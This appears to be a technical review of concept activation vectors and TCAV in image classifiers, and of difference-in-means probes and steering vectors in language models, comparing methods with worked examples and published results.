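| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
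| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | dotted | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.02) |

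The TCAV scores vary much less across the layers of GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2, partly because the third stage trains the vectors to reduce this variation. Its loss includes the variance of the scores across layers, with three times the weight of the term that keeps the vectors close to the aligned ones. The lower variation is therefore weak evidence that the new vectors are more accurate.

The averages leave that unresolved too. He et al. regard zigzags as irrelevant to zebras, and the zigzag score falls to about 0.5 in GoogLeNet. But in MobileNetV2 it rises slightly and remains higher than the score for stripes.

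Scores may also differ between layers for good reasons. In Kim and colleagues' results, stripes mattered in earlier layers than race did. A method that evens out the scores would hide such differences. Reporting the scores for several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, takes less work and keeps the differences visible.

### A "red" vector that also means "triangle"

To study entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of a simpler Elements dataset and trained a network on each. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

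The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for "red" were to each other. CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity, so a step towards red was also a step away from blue and green.

The overlap affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers in the first network, but red also scored highly in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used colour.

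This argument is weaker than it looks. In the second version, every red striped object is a triangle, so red is a reliable clue. A network could use it as extra evidence and still recognise blue striped triangles by their shape. Testing whether it uses red would require showing it a red striped square, which the second version never contains.

The concept images probably contributed as well. Each picture for "red" showed four red objects with shapes "that occur within the dataset". If this rule also applied to the second version, the concept set for red contained only red triangles. The vector would then also encode triangles, even in a network that represented colour and shape separately. Adding red squares and circles to the concept set might solve the problem without a new method.

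### Making the vectors perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, correct the vectors instead of the images. They compute CAVs for many concepts together and add a penalty for pairs that aren't at right angles. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ contains all their cosine similarities, and the penalty is

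$$\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences from the identity matrix $I$. This is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The rest of the loss is PatternCAV's, which pulls each vector towards its difference of means. A weight, $\alpha$, sets the strength of the penalty, and the user can give more weight to pairs that are particularly entangled.

They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "beard", "necktie" and "blond hair", and on cartoon birds whose beaks and tails they had correlated. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, the vectors separated images with and without the concept nearly as well as before, although separation improved for some concepts and worsened for others. In VGG16, "pale skin" improved most and "young" worsened most. With a very high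 $\alpha$, separation collapsed because the vectors became perpendicular without pointing towards their concepts.

The penalty helps in the earlier example with stripes and grass, where the pure directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1) but the mean difference for stripes was (1, 0.6). If the two groups are the same size, the mean difference for grass is (0.6, 1). Turning both vectors outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular recovers the pure directions exactly.

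Now suppose the network represents beards as (1, 0) and moustaches as (0.8, 0.6), which are similar directions because both involve facial hair. Suppose also that beards are equally common among people with and without moustaches. The mean differences then already point in the correct directions, and making them perpendicular turns each one 27 degrees away from its correct direction.

Cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases, because it is high both when two concepts often appear together in the pictures and when the network represents them similarly. Changing PatternCAV's regression to predict the activation from both labels at once would recover the correct directions in both examples, as long as the concepts' effects on the activation add together. The directions wouldn't have to be at right angles. This method requires labels for both concepts on every picture, and it fails if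 the concepts always appear together, as red and triangles do in the third version of Elements.

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from editing activations with the vectors. In a generative model of faces, adding the ordinary "necktie" vector also gave people moustaches and glasses, while the perpendicular vector added the tie with fewer side effects.

In another test, Erogullari and colleagues printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. VGG16 learned to use the timestamp to recognise blond hair. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations helped only slightly on pictures with timestamps and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. The network did well on both when the perpendicular vector was subtracted instead.

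Timestamps appeared mainly on blond people, so the ordinary vector probably contained a good deal of "blond hair", which the network needs for its task. That would explain the harm to clean pictures. The perpendicular vector had to avoid the direction for blond hair, one of the 40 labelled attributes. The method can only protect labelled concepts, and the result might not carry over to concepts that are less separate than timestamps and hair colour, such as beards and moustaches.

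### When the concept goes together with the class

Entanglement distorts a TCAV score most when the concept is correlated with the class. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network's prediction stayed the same when the researchers changed a bar's colour, which showed that it had learned to ignore colour. But colour still had a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible.

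They suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably made the TCAV score misleading, much as grass gave stripes a high score in the earlier example. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, and the second is 1 for green and 0 for red. If the concept images come from the training data, 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones are vertical, so the mean difference for green is (0.8, 1). If the network uses only orientation, the gradient for "vertical" is (1, 0). Scaling the mean difference to length 1 gives a sensitivity of 0.62 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.

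Goyal and colleagues propose measuring the effect of changing the concept in the picture itself. For a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)].$$

The term $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to each picture and leaving everything else unchanged. The effect is the average output with the concept minus the average output without it, and it was zero for the bars. Computing it requires neither a CAV nor a choice of layer, and it measures the size of the change as well as its sign.

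Changing only the concept is difficult in real photographs. One can redraw an artificial bar in the other colour, but to test whether a classifier for doctors depends on gender, one would need the same photographs with women in the same clothes and positions as the men. Goyal and colleagues approximate such pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model trained on the classifier's own training pictures. It generates two pictures from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and they average the difference in the classifier's output across such pairs.

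But if bicycles and cars usually appear together in the training pictures, the generative model may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method reduces confounding but probably doesn't remove it. Some concepts also can't be changed alone, since adding one of two mutually exclusive concepts requires removing the other.

Balancing the examples takes less work. In the bar example, the difference between green and red is (0, 1) among both vertical and horizontal bars, so the average is also (0, 1) and the sensitivity is correctly zero.

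Schnoor and colleagues made this kind of correction in the bird experiment in *α-TCAV*. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a vector computed by comparing all birds with the attribute to all birds without it may partly represent species. They computed a second reference vector by taking the difference between birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaging the results. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two vectors.

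Smoothing the score can't fix this, because it accounts only for random error in the vector. In some cases, using more images moved the smoothed scores slightly further from the balanced reference, because the random error shrank and left the systematic difference between the two directions more visible.

The balanced vector may also be wrong. Balancing removes only the influence of species, and only for species in which some pictures show the attribute and others don't. Within a species, the label may still depend on the camera angle or the bird's age, and the vector would then partly reflect those.

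### The choice of comparison images

The comparison images affect a mean-difference CAV as much as the concept images do. In the four-point example, with a gradient of (0, 1), the sensitivity before scaling is −1 with the original comparison mean of (1, 2). Keeping the same concept images but changing the comparison mean to (1, 0) makes the sensitivity +1, which reverses the conclusion.

In their earlier paper, *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues warn that people choose the comparison images rather arbitrarily, although TCAV scores can depend strongly on them. They show with ResNet-18 that someone can deliberately shift the scores to favor a particular result. Readers of a TCAV study therefore need to know which comparison images it used and whether other reasonable choices gave similar scores.

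Concept images can also be manipulated. He et al. used a known attack to alter pictures of dots so that their activations resembled those of stripes. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the "dotted" score for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96. With the global vector, which combines layers, the score rose less, from 0.38 to 0.49, but the average over all layers still rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

### Position in the image

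Flattening a layer's activation keeps each position in the image separate, so stripes on the left and stripes on the right affect different entries. If the concept images have stripes only on the left, the concept vector represents "stripes on the left".

To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the CAV into the layer's grid and calculate the length of its part at each position, which they call the spatial norm. For a layer with two positions and two channels, the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has norms of 5 and 0, so the second position contributes nothing to the sensitivity. Concept sets with objects all over the picture gave roughly even norms on average, although the norms of individual CAVs could still be uneven. When the researchers restricted stripes or red objects to one area of the picture, the norms were highest in the matching part of the grid.

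They also used this property to test a network. They added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements and computed separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. For this class, the score was high for stripes on the left but often no different from random for stripes on the right, which matches how the class is defined. An ordinary "striped" vector would not have shown that the position of the stripes mattered.

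Pooling the activations removes this dependence on position but makes such tests impossible. Randomly flipping or shifting the concept images is a less drastic remedy. Nicolson and colleagues also found some evidence of position-dependent vectors in transformers, but spatial norms can't be used to show the dependence there.

### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

Some concepts may not correspond to a direction. Suppose one number in a layer measures brightness and the concept is "badly exposed", which covers pictures that are too dark or too bright. If the concept images have values of −2 and 2 and the random images have values of −0.5 and 0.5, both means are 0, so there is no mean-difference CAV. No single threshold separates the two sets either.

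A kernel classifier can handle this by comparing a new activation with each training example:

$$q(a) = \sum_i y_i \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_i \rVert^2\right),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for concept images and −1 for random ones. (A trained classifier would also give each example its own weight.) In the example, $q$ is 0.63 at 2 and at −2, but −1.49 at 0. The concept is then the region where $q$ is positive. Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, likewise represent a concept as a region instead of a vector.

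A region has no single direction to add or subtract. More of the concept means more brightness for bright pictures and less for dark ones. The gradient of $q$ at each picture can be used as a local CAV, as can the gradient of any smooth function that predicts the concept from the activation. But if that function is linear, its gradient is the classifier's weight vector, so this approach has the same problem with distractors. Curved boundaries fit chance patterns even more easily than flat ones, so they need particularly careful testing on unseen images.

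Concepts that come in degrees are easier to handle. If each picture has a measured amount of redness instead of a yes-or-no label, PatternCAV's regression still gives one vector, whose entries are the average change in each activation per unit of redness. For activations of (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) at redness 0, 0.5 and 1, the vector is (2, 0). This requires a measurement for every picture and assumes that each extra unit of redness changes the activations by the same amount.

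### From small steps to large ones

Even if a vector stands for the concept it is named after, the sensitivity it gives measures only the effect of small changes in that concept. This sensitivity is zero for a picture with so many stripes that slightly more or fewer would not change the zebra logit. Suppose the logit is $2\min(s, 1)$, where $s$ is the amount of stripes along a perfect CAV. At $s = 3$, the sensitivity is zero, but removing all the stripes would lower the logit by 2.

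Adding up the sensitivities along the way gives the full effect. For a path from an activation without stripes, $a_0$, to the picture's activation $a_0 + sv$, with $v$ of length 1,

$$h(a_0 + sv) - h(a_0) = \int_0^s \nabla h(a_0 + uv)\cdot v \; du .$$

In the example, the sensitivity is 2 for the first unit of the path and 0 for the other two, which gives 2.

The integral is unnecessary for a straight path along a single CAV, because running the second part of the network at the two ends of the path gives the same difference in output. It is useful when the path goes from a neutral starting point to the picture's real activation and changes many concepts at once. Multiplying the average sensitivity along this path by the distance travelled in the CAV's direction gives the concept's share of the change in output. This may take dozens of gradients per picture instead of one, and the result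 depends on the starting point. The path may also pass through activations that no real picture produces, where the network's behaviour is hard to interpret.

### Checking a vector's name

Nicolson and colleagues tested their recommendations on a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They used 12 expert-labelled medical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, and added three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

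The vectors for the medical concepts were much less convincing than their TCAV scores. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. But the vectors were only 50–65% accurate at separating concept images from random ones. Using comparison images without the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings were then often the most similar. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity only with the one for irregular vascular structures.

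Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared comparison images. Another possible reason, judging by the concepts' names, is that both vectors point from images without visible vessels to images with them, so both partly mean "vessels are present". A relative CAV that compares irregular structures with regular ones would remove this shared part. The researchers concluded that the scores for the medical concepts had no reliable interpretation with either kind of comparison image.

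The vectors for the shortcuts were 80–90% accurate, but the results were inconclusive. The score for rulers was above the random level in one layer and below it in another, although the accuracy was almost the same in both. For dark borders, the spatial norms were high mainly at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the images improved the accuracy but didn't make the norms much more even.

A name deserves trust only after the vector has passed several checks:

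1. The vector separates unseen images from a different source. If the concept images came from a search engine, the test images should come from the data that the network will actually process.
2. Its similarities with other vectors match a pattern that the researcher wrote down beforehand, including at least one opposite concept and one that often appears in the same pictures.
3. The sign of the score stays the same with comparison images that match the concept images in background, style and class.
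4. The vector points in roughly the same direction when the researcher computes it separately within each class, species or hospital.
5. The spatial norms cover the expected parts of the picture, and the scores agree across several layers in which the vector is accurate.
6. Adding the concept to a few dozen pictures, or removing it, moves their activations along the vector more than along the vectors of related concepts. The class's score changes in the direction that the sensitivity predicts.

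The editing check is the hardest to pass by accident, because it compares the vector with a real change in the picture. It is easy to run for timestamps and coloured bars, but for irregular vascular structures it requires a very good image editor and a dermatologist to confirm that the edit changed nothing else.

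## How are concept vectors computed and used in language models?

To compute a mean-difference CAV for a language model, researchers use two sets of texts instead of images. They average the model's activations over texts that show a concept, such as true statements or cheerful replies, and subtract the average over texts that don't. They usually call the result a difference-in-means vector or, when they add it to the activations to change the output, a steering vector.

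Language-model researchers arrived at this vector largely without drawing on TCAV. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite neither Kim and colleagues nor Haufe and colleagues, although they prefer the difference of means to logistic regression for much the same reason as Pahde and colleagues. Some researchers also use the classifier version. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines both versions, one as a difference between two mean activations and the other as the normal to a logistic-regression boundary. In SwordBench, Zaigrajew and colleagues list methods from both fields as ways of extracting CAVs.

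### Texts in place of images

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it, the activation of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

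$$h_{i,\ell} = e_i + \sum_{j \le \ell} \bigl(\text{attention}_{i,j} + \text{feed-forward}_{i,j}\bigr),$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that the model looks up for the token itself. A vector that someone adds after one layer therefore stays in the total that all later layers read.

In a language model, the activation of one token has several thousand numbers, compared with hundreds of thousands in a flattened layer of an image model. A classifier trains quickly on an activation this small, so speed is a much weaker reason to prefer the difference of means than it is for image models.

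The texts often come in pairs that differ only in the concept. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the method Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs. With $n$ pairs, the result is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\bigr) = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- ,$$

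so pairing doesn't change the formula. What it does is make topic, length and style equally common in both sets, which the striped and random photographs in the earlier example with grass were not.

To keep this balance, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement about which country each city is in. They drew each country for the false statements as often as it appeared in the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be mostly true.

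True statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" contain closely associated words, and false ones don't. Suppose the model represents truth as (1, 0) and this association as (0, 1). The mean difference between true and false statements is then (1, 1). Among negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the false ones contain the associated words, so the mean difference is (1, −1). Computing the mean difference over equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives (1, 0), the direction for truth alone.

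### Choosing a token and a layer

A text gives an activation for every token at each layer, whereas an image gives only one per layer. Each token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the activation at "bar" can't reflect which kind of bar is meant. The concept vector should therefore come from a token late enough in the text for the concept to be clear.

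Marks and Tegmark located such tokens by patching, or copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved every activation, and pasted them one at a time into the Chicago run. Three groups of activations made the answer "TRUE" more likely: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt.

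Marks and Tegmark took their vectors from the full stop at the end of the statement, in layer 15, because the activations at the city's name probably represent the city and those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. They are less certain about larger models. LLaMA-2-70B stored information about the whole statement at the full stop for statements about cities, but not for Spanish translations.

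Other researchers choose the layer and token position by trial. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) computes a candidate vector for every combination of the two, then selects the final vector from this set. Sadeghi and Becker chose the last token of the text and a layer a little under halfway through each model. When they later tried ten depths, this layer's average accuracy at detecting concepts was almost as high as the best layer's.

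Another option is to average activations over all the tokens of a reply, as in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Steering then acts on individual tokens, whose activations can be distributed differently from the averages used to compute the vector.

### Reading and steering

To read a concept, researchers project the activation $h$ onto the vector. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model is generating text:

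$$\text{reading} = h \cdot v, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v .$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers away from the concept. For $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading is 2. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ gives $h' = (5, 5)$, whose reading is 7. The reading always rises by $\alpha$, so only the model's output can show whether steering worked.

TCAV's sensitivity describes an infinitely small step of this kind, while steering takes a finite one, as the earlier version of TCAV did.

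Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as differences in means for character traits. An automated procedure produces the contrasting texts from just a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then project activations onto the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that appeared during further training. Later researchers made ten such vectors for a standard five-dimension model of personality, one for each end of each dimension, and showed that they could combine the vectors by arithmetic.

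Using one vector for both purposes is convenient, but the filter and pattern argument suggests that a trained classifier would often be better for monitoring. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case where activations with and without a behaviour overlap considerably along the difference of means, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

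### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of means, which they call a mass-mean probe, with logistic regression. They computed vectors from statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger, and used them to try to change the model's answers about Spanish words, such as whether "carne" means "meat".

They measured success by the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the vector raises it to 0.3 for false statements. The vector has then closed 0.9 of a gap of 1.2, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. They also subtracted the vector from true statements and scored the opposite change in the same way.

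In each cell below, the score for making false statements look true comes before the score for making true statements look false:

| Source of the vector | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
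| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means was much better at changing the smaller model's answers. Averaged over the four sources made of true and false statements, it scored 0.72 in the 13B model, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where the averages were 0.83 and 0.79.

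The lengths of the vectors may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would raise its score on that vector's own probe to that of the average true statement. For the difference of means, the resulting step is the full difference $\delta$. For a classifier's direction at an angle $\phi$ to $\delta$, the step has length $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\phi$. If the cosine is 0.3, the classifier's step is less than a third as long as $\delta$. Comparing the methods fairly requires adjusting the strength for each one.

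A vector can switch a model's answers from "FALSE" to "TRUE" without representing truth, so this effect alone doesn't justify calling it a truth vector. The vectors in the last row of the table came from texts that were neither true nor false and differed only in whether the last token was likely. On some sets of statements, these vectors classified truth worse than guessing. Yet in the 13B model, the mean-difference vector from these texts changed answers more than the one from the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true Spanish translations are also much more probable text.

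Very different vectors can also have similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the difference of means with the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 (an angle of about 123 degrees), but their effects on behaviour differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, which the paper treats as equivalent. The effects would also be close if neither vector changed the behaviour much, so the result is a stronger reason to distrust weak steering effects than strong ones.

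### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. It measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. The test texts without the concept included difficult cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

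To evaluate steering, another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

These are the averages over four combinations of model and layer:

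| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

(For detection, "prompting" means asking another language model to rate the text.)

The linear probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each method and concept, so the probe's lower score is unlikely to be due to steering too weakly. Increasing the strength always made replies follow the instruction less well, and in earlier layers, too much strength also made the concept less apparent.

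GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the training texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ones without it, so both methods' vectors could partly represent differences in how the two models write. Detection couldn't depend on these differences alone, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the difficult negatives, but part of each steering step may have changed the style.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference at steering. It also produces a single vector and steers by adding it to the model's activations, but it trains that vector to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the texts that contain it. The filter and pattern argument explains why a probe can be bad at steering, but it doesn't establish that the mean difference is the best vector for the job. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the vectors.

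A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each learned feature, one in the encoder for detecting the feature and one in the decoder for adding it back. Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues to explain why the decoder's vectors are the more natural representation of a feature. In AxBench, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

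Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because their features had poor labels. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. Steering with these features still scored lower than prompting, but on several sites it scored about as high as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench.

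This is good evidence that some features steer well, but it doesn't show that they steer better than a mean difference. Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that already had a matching feature, while Wu and colleagues used a fixed list of 500. The new concepts seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. A direct comparison would require computing mean differences for the same Stack Exchange tags.

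### When is the mean difference the best direction to edit?

In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference when the direction that the model uses is unknown. The argument makes these assumptions:

- The model reads its own version of the concept with a linear function, $\eta(h) = \beta \cdot h + c$. Nobody knows $\beta$, and the model's concept may differ from the one that the researcher labelled.
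- This function predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess does. The measure of error must be convex and must not increase as the prediction moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for logistic regression and SVMs qualify.
- The edit adds a vector of fixed length to the activation.
- The mean difference $\delta$ is exact, with no error from a limited number of texts.

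Under these assumptions, $\beta \cdot \delta$ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the model's average reading would be no higher for texts with the concept than for texts without it. Replacing every reading with its group's average wouldn't increase the expected error, because the error is convex. Replacing both group averages with the overall average wouldn't increase it either, because each average would move towards its group's correct label or stay the same. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the model's reading, which contradicts the second assumption.

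Adding the mean difference $\delta$ therefore always raises the model's reading, and no other direction guarantees this. Any other direction either points opposite to $\delta$, which lowers the reading, or has a component perpendicular to $\delta$. In the second case, a $\beta$ that satisfies the assumptions can oppose the perpendicular component strongly enough that the edit lowers the reading.

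The earlier example with a distractor shows the danger. With $\beta = (0.2, 1)$, a step of length 1 along the mean difference, (1, 0), raises the reading by 0.2, but a step of the same length along the best classifier's direction, (1.1, −1), lowers it by 0.52.

However, this $\beta$ predicts the labels correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The argument covers even models that hardly use the labelled concept, and researchers will often have reason to expect a closer match between $\beta$ and the labels. Suppose instead that the model reads the concept with the best classifier's weights, $\beta = (1.1, -1)$. A step of length 1 along the mean difference then raises the reading by 1.1, while a step of that length along the classifier's direction raises it by 1.49. Belrose notes that when $\beta$ is known, the best edit is along $\beta$ itself.

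The guarantee also covers only the sign of the change. If we shrink $\beta$ towards zero and adjust the constant, the function still predicts better than a constant guess, so the guaranteed increase can be arbitrarily small. The argument assumes that the model's reading is linear, so it does not cover steps so large that later layers respond differently or the text becomes incoherent.

A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the result to erasing a concept. Removing each activation's component along $\delta$ makes the two class means equal, so no linear classifier can predict the labels better than a constant guess.

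### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a direct check of the filter and pattern formula, using 150 probes trained to separate two language models' activations on successful and failed attempts at a task. Converting a probe's weights into a pattern gave almost exactly the difference of means, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The median similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B (an angle of about 73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees).

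The weights also varied more than the means did with the choice of training questions. Each probe had five versions, each trained without a different fifth of the data. The median similarity between a probe's two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the means.

Sadeghi and Becker asked which direction steers best. They used the ridge-regression family, $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, in which the direction shifts from one suited to classification towards the difference of means, $\delta$, as $\lambda$ grows. They tested these directions on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using true and false answers to questions for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment.

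They compared the vectors at the same side effect instead of the same length. For each vector, they chose the strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount on unrelated sentences. Their measure of this change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$K = \sum_t p_0(t) \ln \frac{p_0(t)}{p_1(t)},$$

averaged over the sentences, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after steering. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each and steering changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, $K$ is about 0.02. A vector therefore can't win simply by disturbing the model more.

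In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best detection direction in 59 of 60 cases. These results support the filter and pattern account better than the earlier comparisons do, because the tests covered the range between the two vectors and controlled for side effects.

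The difference of means wasn't always the best direction for steering, though. For sentiment, a direction between the difference of means and the classifier's direction steered 27–56% more strongly at the same level of side effects. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched, and it depended on the layer and the steering method. These results are consistent with Belrose's argument, because the safest direction when we don't know how a model reads the concept needn't be the strongest for a particular model.

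Sadeghi and Becker also transferred vectors between models, using linear maps fitted on ordinary text. They applied the map from the first model to the second to steering vectors, and the transpose of the map from the second to the first to probes. Text2Concept turned a phrase's vector into a filter in the classifier's layer in the same way as the probes. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance detection performance of the second model's own probes. The difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

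They then computed a difference of means for "unknown" and used it to steer the models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to a factual question. Steering increased the share of "I don't know" replies by 18–44 percentage points when a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2–5 points when the model kept giving the same wrong answer. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one, even when the model had given the correct answer in another attempt.
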